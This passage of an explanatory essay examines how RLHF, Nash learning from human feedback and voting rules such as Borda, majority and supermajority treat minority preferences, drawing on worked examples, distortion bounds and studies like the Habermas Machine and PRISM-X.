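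average reward − λ × KL divergence

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and λ sets the price of moving.

Let p be the probability that the trained model gives answer A, and p₀ the probability that the starting model did. Shifting a little probability from B to A raises the average reward in proportion to r_A − r_B. It raises the penalty in proportion to λ × [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀))]. At the best value of p, the two are equal, which gives:

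p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × exp((r_A − r_B)/λ)

When there are more than two answers, each one's final probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/λ).

If the starting model gives A and B equally often and the reward gap is ln 1.5, the trained model's odds of giving A are 1.5 to the power of 1/λ. At λ = 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, so the model gives A 60% of the time. At λ = 0.1, they are about 58 to 1, and it gives A 98% of the time.

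If the same 40% of users prefer the B-style answer to every question, they get it 40% of the time at λ = 1 and less than 2% of the time at λ = 0.1. This drop is an improvement if A is correct and B is a mistake. But if people want different things, a weak penalty means the minority almost never gets the answer it prefers, even when the vote is fairly close.

### A lopsided starting model

Starting models rarely give two answers equally often. This table shows how often the trained model gives A, which 60% of people prefer, from three different starting points:

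| λ | A starts at 10% | A starts at 50% | A starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 60% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 69% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 46% | 88% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 87% | 98% | 99.8% |

At λ = 1, people's choices barely shift a model that starts out strongly favouring one answer, so the group that prefers the other answer does badly, even if it is the majority. A lower λ gives people's choices more influence, but it also exaggerates the majority's lead. If A, the majority's answer, starts at 90%, no value of λ can bring it down to 60%, because training only raises the share of the answer with the higher reward.

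In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the model virtually ignores the minority's preference. This can happen even if the rewards match people's preferences perfectly, because an answer that starts with a probability near zero tends to stay there.

They looked for this in two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, by generating two replies to each prompt. The starting model often gave one reply nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. However, a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words and word fragments, so a long reply is usually far less probable than a short one. People can also express the same opinion in countless ways, so a model might be a thousand times more likely to produce one exact text than another, yet express the two opinions equally often. These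 experiments are therefore good evidence that the starting models strongly favor some texts over others, but only weak evidence that they strongly favor some viewpoints over others.

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output. In theory, the trained model would then give A exactly 60% of the time, whatever it did before training. But the simplest version made OPT-1.3B produce near-gibberish, because the bonus also rewarded meaningless text. A second version applied the bonus only to text that the starting model was reasonably likely to produce. This version reduced the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B, so more than half of it remained in both models.

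### Taking a majority before training

Developers can also enlarge the majority's lead before they calculate any rewards. Suppose they show each pair of answers to three annotators and record only which answer got more votes. If 60% of annotators prefer A, the probability that at least two out of three choose it is:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

The recorded data now favour A by 65% to 35%, and the reward gap rises from 0.41 to 0.61. At λ = 0.1, if the model starts out giving A and B equally often, B's share of the answers falls from 1.7% to 0.2%. With five annotators per pair, the data would favour A by 68% to 32%. As the panel grew very large, almost every label would favour A, and the best-fitting reward gap would grow without limit.

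*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent AI projects reduce annotators' judgments to majority labels and treat the disagreement as noise. As Coyne argues, this is easier to defend when annotators are judging a matter of fact than when they hold different standards.

### Why RLHF is not simply majority rule

When there are more than two answers, RLHF can fail to rank the majority's favourite first. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that Bradley–Terry rewards rank answers in the same order as the Borda rule, which scores each answer by how often people prefer it to the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair of answers compared equally often, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

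When the rewards fit the data as well as possible, the formula exactly predicts each answer's average win rate. Raising an answer's reward always raises its predicted win rate, so an answer that wins more often on average must have a higher reward.

Suppose 60% of people rank A first, B second and C third, while the other 40% rank B first, C second and A third. A is most people's first choice and also the Condorcet winner, since it beats both B and C by 60% to 40%. B loses to A but wins every comparison with C, so its average win rate is 70%, compared with 60% for A and 20% for C. B therefore gets the highest reward, about 0.3 more than A's. If all three answers start out equally likely and λ = 0.1, the trained model gives B about 95% of the time.

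In this case, RLHF protects the minority from an answer they rank last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, though critics complain that it also favours blandness.

This protection is fragile because it depends on which other answers people compare. Without C, A would have won by 60% to 40%. C might be just a slightly worse paraphrase of B. If the third answer were instead a worse paraphrase of A, which the 40% also ranked below B, A's average win rate would rise to 80% and B's would fall to 40%. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models tend to generate many near-copies of the same answer, so the number of copies can influence the rewards. A group could gain or lose because of how often the model rephrased an answer.

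The majority can also remove the protection on purpose. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer C to B, the average win rates would be 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

### When it does follow the majority

With only two answers, the Borda rule is the same as majority rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American universities. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a government grant for students from low-income families. Most users are well off and would rather see something else, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but it leaves the poor minority worse off than if the developers had not changed the chatbot's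 advice on grants, because poorer students may never learn how they could afford to go.

RLHF also follows majorities if developers replace every comparison with the verdict of a large enough panel. Each answer's rank then depends on how many others it beats by majority vote, so a Condorcet winner, which beats them all, ranks first. RLHF follows majorities too if one set of rewards can reproduce all the pooled win rates exactly, because one answer then has a higher reward than another whenever more than half of people prefer it. No set of rewards can reproduce the win rates exactly in the example with A, B and C.

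Real reward models are less predictable than these theorems suggest. They use the same parameters to score answers to every question, so the score for each answer can't be set independently. According to Halpern and colleagues, a reward model can then rank one answer above another even though every annotator prefers the other, because getting that comparison wrong improves its fit to other comparisons. The rewards may therefore conflict with the preferences of a majority, a minority or everyone.

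Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that developers could at least detect where people disagree by training the reward model to estimate a range of scores for each answer. They tested this on comparisons in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. For one version of their method, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the data covered only helpfulness, 77% when they covered only harmlessness, and 53% when they combined the two. The drop revealed a conflict in the data even though the model had no information about which question each annotator had answered, but developers would still need to find out who was on each side.

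### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Sometimes no answer beats all the others. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To match each result, the preferred answer's reward would have to be ln 2 higher than the other's. All three gaps can't exist at once, because A's reward would then have to be higher than itself. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward, so the comparisons have no effect on how often the model gives each one.

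Voting theorists have an alternative called a maximal lottery. It is a set of probabilities for the answers, chosen so that no other set would win more than half of comparisons against it on average. In Dong and colleagues' example, the lottery gives each answer a third of the time. If a Condorcet winner exists, the lottery always picks it.

Nash learning from human feedback uses this idea to train language models. Developers first train a model to predict which of two answers people would prefer. They then train the language model to win comparisons against versions of itself, much as Balaguer and colleagues' AI competed for votes against its own copies in the investment game. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side could win more often by changing its answers. Developers usually add a KL penalty here too, which keeps both sides close to the starting model.

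Nash learning is closer to majority rule than RLHF is. In the earlier example, where 60% of people ranked A first and 40% ranked it last, Nash learning without a penalty would always give A, whereas RLHF would settle on B. Adding or removing C would not change Nash learning's result, so irrelevant paraphrases don't affect it in this case. However, the minority loses the protection that RLHF happened to provide.

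### How noisy choices reveal what people care about

So far, we have assumed that each person always picks the answer they prefer. Real people are less consistent, and this inconsistency can help a minority with a lot at stake.

Suppose 60% of people would gain 0.1 from getting A instead of B, and 40% would gain 0.9 from getting B instead of A. The scale runs from 0, for an answer that is worth nothing to someone, to 1, for the best answer they could get. Overall, people would be better off with B, since 40% of 0.9 is 0.36 and 60% of 0.1 is only 0.06. Suppose also that each person picks the answer they value more with this probability:

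1/(1 + exp(−β × gain))

Here β is choice consistency. At β = 5, someone who gains 0.1 from A picks it 62% of the time, while someone who gains 0.9 from B picks it 99% of the time. The people who care less make many choices that cancel out, so B gets more votes even though most people prefer A. The result changes as people become more consistent:

| β | Share of choices for A | How often the trained model gives A (λ = 0.1, equal start) |
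|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 6% |
| 5 | 38% | 1% |
| 10 | 44% | 8% |
| 20 | 53% | 76% |
| 50 | 60% | 98% |

A overtakes B once β passes about 16. Above that, even people with little at stake pick A so reliably that A wins because there are more of them. At β = 50, the comparisons look almost the same as they would if everyone cared equally.

Noise in people's choices reflects how much they gain because people choose less consistently when less is at stake. When β × gain is small, the formula is close to 1/2 + β × gain/4, so the probability that someone picks an answer differs from 1/2 by an amount roughly proportional to their gain from it. Adding up everyone's choices then roughly adds up their gains. But nobody can pick an answer more than 100% of the time, so the choices of people with large gains soon stop reflecting how large those gains are.

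In the Pell Grant example, Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that people always pick the option they value more, so the poorer students' much greater need has no effect. If the well-off students often chose at random because they hardly cared, the AI might still learn to include the information about the grant.

Relying on this would be unwise, because people may waver when a comparison is hard, even if it is important to them. A patient might be unable to tell which of two medical answers is right, although their health depends on it. Someone else might always choose the answer with neater formatting without caring much about it. Developers could even weaken the protection by asking annotators to be more careful. The annotators would make fewer mistakes, but those with little at stake might become as consistent as those with a lot.

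### How much average welfare can be lost

Pooled comparisons can't always show which answer is best for people on average, no matter how many developers collect. Suppose β is 10 and there are very many possible answers. One per cent of people gain 1 from answer A and nothing from any other. The remaining 99% gain nothing from A and about 0.002 from each of the other answers. The 1% almost always choose A, while the 99% prefer the other answers so slightly that every comparison splits 50–50. The data therefore can't distinguish A from the rest, even though A is worth 0.01 on average and the others only 0.002.

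Gölz and colleagues use a population like this to find the limits of what any method can achieve. They measure distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method delivers, so 1 is perfect. If each person provides a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than:

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)

This is 1.08 at β = 1, about 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10. The low figure offers limited reassurance, because at β = 1 people would pick the best possible answer over a worthless one only 73% of the time. At β = 5, they would do so more than 99% of the time, which is probably more realistic.

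Nash learning achieves this limit exactly, with or without a KL penalty, when it has enough comparisons. Without a penalty, RLHF's distortion never exceeds the square of the limit, or about 25 at β = 10, but when β is large, its worst case is at least about twice as bad as Nash learning's. With a penalty, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β.

A tiny minority causes the exponential loss, at the expense of nearly everyone else. Suppose β is 10 and almost everyone gains 1 from answer C, 0.1 from A and nothing from B, while two people in 10,000 gain 1 from B and nothing from the others. People often compare A and B with C but almost never with each other, so the rewards for A and B depend on how each does against C. Both nearly always lose, but the two unusual people raise B's wins to about 2.5 in 10,000, compared with 2.2 for A, so B gets the higher reward.

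This would do no harm if the model could give C, which has by far the highest reward. But suppose the starting model almost never gives C, and the penalty stops training from making C much more common. The model is then limited to A and B, and it gives B, although A is worth 500 times as much to people on average.

For this to happen, the comparisons have to be very different from the starting model's answers. Gölz and colleagues left open how badly RLHF could do if the two matched. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the mismatch causes the exponential loss. They studied a version of RLHF that limits how extreme the rewards can be. In a representative range of penalties, its worst-case distortion grows roughly in proportion to β × B. B is a limit on the mismatch, measured by the logarithm of the ratio between how common an answer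 is in the comparisons and in the starting model's output. If there is no mismatch, the distortion grows only in proportion to β, as it does for Nash learning.

This largely resolves the most alarming result about RLHF, at least for developers who ask people to compare fresh answers from the model they are about to train. Many developers instead reuse old comparisons, as Xiao and colleagues did when they trained their reward models on a public dataset. A plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* makes the stronger claim that without a mismatch, RLHF can be nearly as useful on average as the best possible model. A distortion proportional to β doesn't guarantee this when β is large, because at β = 10 every method has a worst-case distortion of at least 5. RLHF may usually do much better than the worst case, however.

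### Why a good average can hide a neglected group

Suppose 90% of people gain 1 from answer A and nothing from B, while the other 10% gain 1 from B and nothing from A. A model that always gives A produces an average utility of 0.9, the highest possible for a model that treats everyone alike. Its distortion is therefore 1, the lowest possible, but a tenth of its users get nothing. If it gave each answer half of the time, each person's expected utility would be 0.5, but the average would fall to 0.5 and the distortion would rise to 1.8.

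Maximising average utility would probably have kept the information about Pell Grants, because the students who needed it gained so much. But it doesn't protect a persistent minority whose members have no more at stake than everyone else.

The guarantee for Nash learning has the same weakness. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that it covers the population as a whole but not the groups within it. They tested this by using people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. For the group that Nash learning served worst, the distortion averaged 1.28, meaning that the best mix of coffees for that group would have given its members 28% more utility. A method that trains for each group's welfare reduced the distortion to 1.08.

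Developers who collect only one comparison from each person may be unable to tell which answer treats people more equally. Halpern and colleagues describe one answer worth 2 to everybody and another worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the rest. Both are worth 2 on average, and people split evenly between them, just as they would if both answers were worth 2 to everyone.

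## What has been measured in systems trained on people's approval

A worst-case limit such as distortion shows how badly a method could treat people, but not how often minorities lose in practice. Evidence on how often they lose is incomplete. One study records each group's preferences without training a model. Another trains a model but reports only how much people liked it on average.

### Averaging moral preferences for self-driving cars

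The Moral Machine was an online project that asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash, for instance several young passengers or two elderly pedestrians. In 2018, Noothigattu and colleagues proposed turning the answers into a policy by estimating how much weight each person gave to each feature of a crash, averaging everyone's weights, and having the car choose whichever outcome scored higher.

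*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) analyzes mathematically how this would affect a minority. It assumes that everyone within each group has the same preferences, and calculates how often the minority would get its way when it disagrees with the majority.

We can picture each group's weights as an arrow. If crashes vary evenly in every direction, two groups whose arrows are φ degrees apart disagree about φ/180 of them. Suppose the minority is a share α of the population and everyone answers honestly. The average arrow then turns away from the majority's and towards the minority's by an angle ψ, where:

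tan ψ = α sin φ/(1 − α + α cos φ)

The minority wins ψ/φ of the disputed cases. For a minority of 30%, this gives:

| Share of all cases in dispute | Share of disputed cases the minority wins |
|---|---|
| One sixth | 29.6% |
| Half | 25.8% |
| Two thirds | 21.1% |
| Five sixths | 12.5% |

The minority always wins less than its 30% share. It does worst when the groups disagree most, because when the arrows point in nearly opposite directions, the minority's arrow mainly shortens the average without turning it. The minority still wins more under averaging than it would under a separate majority vote on each case, where it would win nothing.

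Averaging also rewards dishonesty. Suppose the groups' arrows are at right angles and the minority reports its own honestly. If the majority tilts its reported arrow about 25 degrees further from the minority's, the average will point exactly along the majority's true arrow. The minority can't counter this because it has too few members to pull the average back. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the two groups' reports settle into an equilibrium, the majority wins every disputed case. If the groups are close in size and almost completely opposed, there may be no equilibrium, and each group will keep wanting to change its report.

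People could do this without conspiring, but they would need to know how large each group was and what the average was likely to be. Someone clicking through pictures of crashes is unlikely to know either. The case in which everyone answers honestly is therefore probably the better guide to what would happen to a minority, though real groups are much less uniform than the model's.

Two alternatives also have drawbacks. Taking the median of each weight removes any one person's incentive to lie, but in this model the majority wins every disputed case even when everyone is honest. Adopting the preferences of one person picked at random gives a 30% minority a 30% chance of having its preferences adopted, but few people would want the ethics of self-driving cars decided by lottery.

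### Group statements and minority critiques

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind trained to write statements that a group would endorse. People in the UK, mostly in groups of five, wrote down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The AI drafted a group statement, the members criticised it, and the AI revised it.

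The system chooses each statement through a simulated election. One language model writes many candidate statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them, based on what that person has written. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the system can combine these rankings by the Schulze method. This voting rule picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and, unlike the Borda rule, prevents near-copies of a statement from changing the result.

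This is close to a pure majority-approval objective, but minorities still influenced the statements at least in proportion to their size. The researchers placed opinions and statements on a numerical scale where 0 is the majority's average opinion and 1 is the minority's. The first statements averaged 0.29, matching the minorities' average share of their groups, which was 29%. After the critiques, the average rose to 0.36, slightly more than that share.

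Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves towards the objectors. The median voter may also help explain the result. If the candidate statements can be ordered from one side of the issue to the other, the median member decides which one wins, and that member is usually a moderate on the majority side. Some compromise would then follow even if nobody cared about the minority.

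The majority also gave up very little, since a statement can acknowledge a worry about 16-year-old voters without taking anything from anyone, while a tax takes people's money. The minority could be different people on each question, so the experiments didn't test what happens to a persistent minority.

Outside judges thought the AI's first statements captured the majority's view better than human mediators' statements did, but they saw no clear difference in how well the minority's view was included. The majority grew in 29–32% of rounds and the minority in 20–26%, though some of the shift towards the majority may have been honest persuasion. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports later critics' objection that endorsement is not enough and that people must also be able to trace and contest how a statement represents them.

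General-purpose models represent people in the minority less well than others when they summarise opinions without a simulated election or a round of critiques. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 1,000 Americans' written opinions about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI had changed their lives. The minority were people who thought most Americans disagreed with them. A separate model, trained on human ratings, scored how well each summary represented each person, from 0 to 1. The minority's scores were lower by up to 0.08 on tariffs and by about 0.02 on AI. Splitting people at random produced gaps of only 0.001 to 0.002.

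A gap of 0.08 is about as large as the difference in overall quality between the best and worst of the 18 models. The researchers also used software to pick out opinions that were unusual in content, and found average gaps of 0.03 and 0.04. The people who held these opinions and the people who felt outnumbered overlapped by less than a tenth. Many who felt outnumbered had written something fairly ordinary, but often hesitantly.

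These results are compatible with the Habermas Machine's, because including the views of two dissenters out of five is much easier than including every unusual view among 1,000 people, and a short summary has to leave something out. But they suggest that the Habermas Machine's fairness to minorities came from its design or its small groups, and that developers can't assume other language models will match it.

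### Who supplies the feedback

All of this assumes that the annotators include members of the minority. Developers choose annotators for RLHF in very different ways. According to Coyne, when OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it tended to reject applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. OpenAI said it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences. Anthropic's 2022 project didn't screen for agreement and mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

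Anthropic's pool was small, however. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists 115 annotators for its public dataset of 169,352 comparisons, an average of nearly 1,500 each. Even if Anthropic had picked the annotators at random, a view held by one person in 200 would more likely than not have been missing. The dataset also doesn't show who made each choice, so nobody can use it to check whether a group lost out.

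When annotators are unrepresentative, the majority view in a population can become the minority view in the data. Suppose 60% of people would like a chatbot to console the bereaved in religious terms, and 40% prefer secular terms. If people in the second group are three times as likely to become annotators, they make up two thirds of the pool. Suppose also that the starting model gives both kinds of answer equally often and the KL penalty is weak (λ = 0.1). RLHF will then follow the majority of annotators and produce the religious answer only about once in a thousand times, although most people wanted it.

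Recruiting in proportion to the population would fix this, but it wouldn't help a group that makes up a small share of the population. Coyne distinguishes a representative pool, which matches the population's proportions, from a diverse one, which covers a wide range of people. Proportions matter if developers want to know what the public thinks, but to learn what could hurt people, they need annotators who would recognise each kind of harm, however rare those annotators are.

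Newer datasets are better. PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, links the choices of 1,500 people from 75 countries to their profiles. Its participants are disproportionately White, Western and English-speaking, however. Zhang and colleagues' dataset, Community Alignment, has 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and about two thirds of its comparisons are not in English.

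Researchers have used data like these to look for groups whose judgments models fail to match. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that the opinions reward models favour are consistently closer to those of some social groups than others. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models that flag offensive content with annotators from ten demographic groups. When calibrated on other datasets, the models agreed least with men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and most with women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. Such comparisons can reveal a gap, but not whether it came from the pool, the majority or something else.

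### What simulated raters can show

In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) programmed 60 simulated raters: 20 preferred concise answers, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical ones. A single reward model trained on all their comparisons predicted the choices of the best-served group 56% of the time and those of the worst-served group 40% of the time.

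The researchers call the best-served group the majority, and conclude that majority preferences dominate RLHF. But all three groups had the same number of raters, so no group was a majority by headcount. The reward model was also right only 47% of the time overall, whereas a model that sided with the majority on every comparison would be right at least half of the time. The 16-point gap is therefore better evidence that this reward model worked badly than that it followed a majority. The researchers didn't use the reward model to train a language model, so the experiment doesn't show what responses anyone would have received.

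Simulated raters still predict individual preferences poorly when they are given more realistic personalities. In *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues invited 530 of the original PRISM participants back to try four chatbots, then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, play each person using their profile. The simulated users ranked the four chatbots in nearly the right order of popularity. But even when GPT-4o was given a person's actual conversations, it picked that person's favourite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. People's own ratings matched their rankings 69% of the time.

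Simulated users may therefore be much more useful for finding out which chatbot is most popular than for finding out who dislikes it. Newer models may imitate people better, but until researchers have checked them against real members of the minority in question, a simulated minority mainly reflects its designers' assumptions.

### Why a group loses out

A model may serve a group badly because the group supplied too few comparisons for the model to learn what its members want. The group may have supplied plenty but been outvoted by people who want something else. Or the model may be able to satisfy both groups but unable to tell which one a user belongs to.

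These causes need different remedies. Suppose 20% of users disagree with everyone else on half of all questions, and a reward model predicts the majority's choice perfectly. Its predictions will be right for the majority every time but for the minority only half the time. Collecting ten times as many comparisons from the same mix of people wouldn't narrow the gap, because it isn't caused by a shortage of data. Telling the model who is asking could close the gap completely, since a chatbot can answer different people differently. That wouldn't work for a tax or a rule for self-driving cars, because the same decision applies to everyone and the minority would still be outvoted.

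Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to questions about gender. They then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups, so a shortage of data from one group could not explain differences between the models. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. The gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was 4.7 points. On toxicity, models trained on women's ratings did 3.4 points better than those trained on men's.

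The groups' feedback therefore changed the models in different ways, which is a precondition for one group outvoting another. But these scores don't measure how satisfied each group would be with its own model or with one trained on everybody's ratings, so they can't show that anyone was outvoted. People within each group also disagreed a great deal about toxicity. Their agreement was between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so someone's gender, race or politics would be only a rough guide to what they want.

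In the same experiments, training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on only the majority rating for each answer. This suggests that keeping only the majority rating discards useful information. But about three people had rated each answer, so keeping every rating also gave the models about three times as many examples, which may account for part of the improvement.

*PRISM-X* tests more directly whether pooling people's preferences hurts them. One chatbot was trained on everyone's PRISM choices together, and another also learned a separate adjustment for each person. If people were often outvoted, they should have much preferred the personalised chatbot to the pooled one. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the pooled chatbot 4.3 points above a generic one, and the personalised chatbot only 1.5 points above the pooled one. Kirk and colleagues conclude that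 training on a diverse population didn't have the drawback one might expect, perhaps because people share many preferences.

This is the most encouraging result for pooled training, but it is an average. If 5% of people had rated the personalised chatbot 20 points higher than the pooled one, they would have added only one point to the overall gap. The personalised chatbot may also have had too little data to learn from, since the typical PRISM participant made 19 comparisons. The pooled chatbot could sometimes infer what people wanted from their questions, because a question about prayer, for example, gives some information about the person asking it.

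Describing the user to the model didn't help. Participants chose a chatbot that had received a description of them 18% of the time, compared with 22% for the generic one. This suggests that a model needs more than a list of someone's characteristics to serve them well. It doesn't prove that such information is useless, because the chatbot with the description also gave shorter answers, which people tend to rate lower.

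Prediction errors are hard to interpret. *PEBS* (2026) trained a single reward model on the PRISM dataset and found that it correctly predicted new people's choices 64% of the time. Some of the errors may reflect minority preferences that the model overrode, but others must come from people choosing inconsistently or the model misjudging an answer that nearly everyone liked.

Zhang and colleagues found a fourth cause: annotators may never see the answer they want. They surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries and compared the values in the answers people preferred with those in 21 models' answers. The models' English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preference scores. When a model wrote four answers to an everyday question, only 15% of the sets, on average, included at least one that reflected traditional values.

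To test whether this matters for training, Zhang and colleagues kept the questions from PRISM but changed the answers on offer. They simulated a consistent annotator with an AI judge that picked whichever answer best fitted a given set of values. With the original answers, training barely changed the models. With four answers from a model asked to "represent diverse values", the trained models beat the untrained ones about 70–90% of the time. The same number of annotators, asked the same questions, could teach a model far more or far less about a minority's values depending on which answers the developers showed them.

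PRISM's own answers had this problem, which complicates the encouraging result from *PRISM-X*. Two people who want different things may well pick the same answer from four similar ones, and so appear to agree.

Community Alignment could help separate the causes, because its annotators chose among more varied answers and at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 questions. Researchers could train one reward model on everyone's choices and measure its accuracy for each group. If accuracy for the minority rose when they removed some of the majority's comparisons, the minority had been outvoted. If it rose only when they added comparisons from the minority while keeping the proportions the same, the problem was a shortage of data. If it rose when they included who made each choice in the model's input, the model had been unable to distinguish the groups.

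## Supermajorities, vetoes and fixed protections

Collecting more data from the same mix of people doesn't help an outvoted group, but changing the voting rule might. The best-known change is a supermajority rule, which sets the threshold for passing a proposal above half of the votes, such as at two thirds. If the proposal falls short, the default stays in place.

### The cost of reaching agreement

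James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), asked how many votes a group should require before it acts. As the requirement rises, you can expect less harm from measures other people pass, and under unanimity you can block any measure that would harm you. But reaching agreement also takes more time and effort, especially near unanimity, when each of the last few voters can hold out for a concession. The best requirement minimizes the combined burden of expected harm and decision-making effort. Buchanan and Tullock saw no special reason to choose a simple majority, and expected people to want stricter rules for decisions that could ruin them than for routine ones.

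Rae objected that people can also suffer when a measure they need fails. In his committee of five, the 32 equally likely combinations of votes turn out as follows for any one member:

| Votes required | An unwanted measure passes | A wanted measure fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 in 32 | 5 in 32 |
| 4 | 1 in 32 | 11 in 32 |
| 5 | 0 in 32 | 15 in 32 |

If getting an unwanted measure is as bad as missing a wanted one, simple majority is best, in line with the Rae–Taylor theorem. If it is more than one and a half times as bad, requiring four votes is better. If it is more than four times as bad, unanimity is best, leaving aside the time and effort of bargaining. A landowner who fears confiscation might reasonably want unanimity, but a person with no income usually has more to fear from inaction.

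### Why 64% can prevent cycles

Supermajority rules can also stop votes from going round in circles. Caplin and Nalebuff showed in 1988 that a requirement of 64% is enough under certain conditions, however many dimensions the options have. Each voter must prefer options closer to their own favourite. The voters' favourites must also be spread fairly smoothly around a single centre, without separate camps or long thin tails. (Formally, their density must be concave.)

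In a vote between two options, each voter backs the one closer to their favourite, so a line divides the two groups of supporters. Under these conditions, the voters on the opposite side of the line from the average of everybody's favourites can make up at most 1 − 1/e of the electorate, or about 63.2%. If 64% support a change, the average must therefore be on their side. Every successful change brings policy closer to the average, so a series of changes can never return to where it began.

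The conditions don't hold when people divide money. Ana, Ben and Cara can cycle even under a 64% rule, because two out of three is 67%. In a group of 100, only unanimity is sure to stop the cycle. Even where 64% is enough, the rule guarantees only that voting stops at some outcome, which may be the default.

### Whom a two-thirds rule protects

In the earlier tax example, mean income was 100 before tax, median income was 80, and a simple majority chose a tax of one third. The effect of a two-thirds rule also depends on how the other incomes are distributed. Suppose incomes are lognormal, a common approximation in which their logarithms follow a bell curve. About 63% of people then earn less than the mean.

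At most 63% of people would gain from a tax, so no tax can win more than 63% of the vote against zero. A town that starts without a tax will therefore never adopt one under a two-thirds rule. A tax of one third would fail with 58% of the vote, and a person with no income would receive nothing instead of 28.

Suppose the town starts with a tax rate of 50%. The poorest third earn less than 60% of the mean income and don't want the tax lowered. A proposal to cut it to a rate of one third would win 57% of the vote, which is enough to pass under simple majority rule but not under a two-thirds rule.

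| Starting tax | Payment under simple majority | Payment under a two-thirds rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28 | 0 |
| 50% | 28 | 38 |

Under the same rule, the poorest lose 28 in one case and gain an extra 10 in the other, although the voters are identical. A supermajority rule protects whoever benefits from the default. In this example, any tax between zero and 50% would survive once it was in place. The exact requirement matters too, since a 60% rule would let a town with no tax adopt a rate of up to about 22%.

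A supermajority rule also protects a group only if the group is big enough to block a proposal. The 30 residents who lost every vote in the town of 100 would still lose under a two-thirds rule, because the other 70 are more than two-thirds of the town. And if one side wins a supermajority, it can rewrite the default, which its opponents would then need a supermajority to change. *When Should the Majority Rule?* gives the example of Hungary's Fidesz party, which used the parliamentary supermajority it won in 2010 to impose a new constitution and rewrite campaign and media laws to its opponents' disadvantage.

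### Protection from shifting coalitions

The political scientist Anthony McGann argued in 2004 that minorities are safer under majority rule than under supermajority rules. He judged each rule by the worst outcome a person could be stuck with because no winning coalition that included them would overturn it. Requiring more votes makes more outcomes impossible to overturn, so the worst of them may get worse and cannot improve. Majority rule gives the best guarantee because it requires the fewest votes possible without allowing contradictory decisions to pass.

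When Ana and Ben shared the money and left Cara with nothing, majority rule let Cara win Ana over with a better offer. If any change had required everyone's agreement, Ben would have blocked it and Cara would still have nothing.

McGann gives an example with eight voters in groups of three, three and two, each wanting something different. When five votes are enough, any two groups can win together, so the smallest group is as useful a partner as the others. When a change takes six votes, the two larger groups can agree on a compromise that the smallest cannot block. In McGann's view, the threat of losing a partner leads majorities to include more people than they need. He points to the Netherlands and Sweden, where simple majorities in parliament can pass laws and politics is unusually consensual. In the United States, by contrast, senators used supermajority rules to obstruct civil rights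 laws.

This defence works only if some members of the majority are willing to change sides. The 30 outvoted residents have nobody to bargain with, because the other 70 always want the opposite. Under majority rule, they can neither pass nor block anything. If a change took 71 votes, they could keep the default, which would help them a lot if it was tolerable but not if it was the source of their complaint. McGann's guarantee also applies to people who don't yet know what their interests or the default will be, whereas a persistent minority often knows both.

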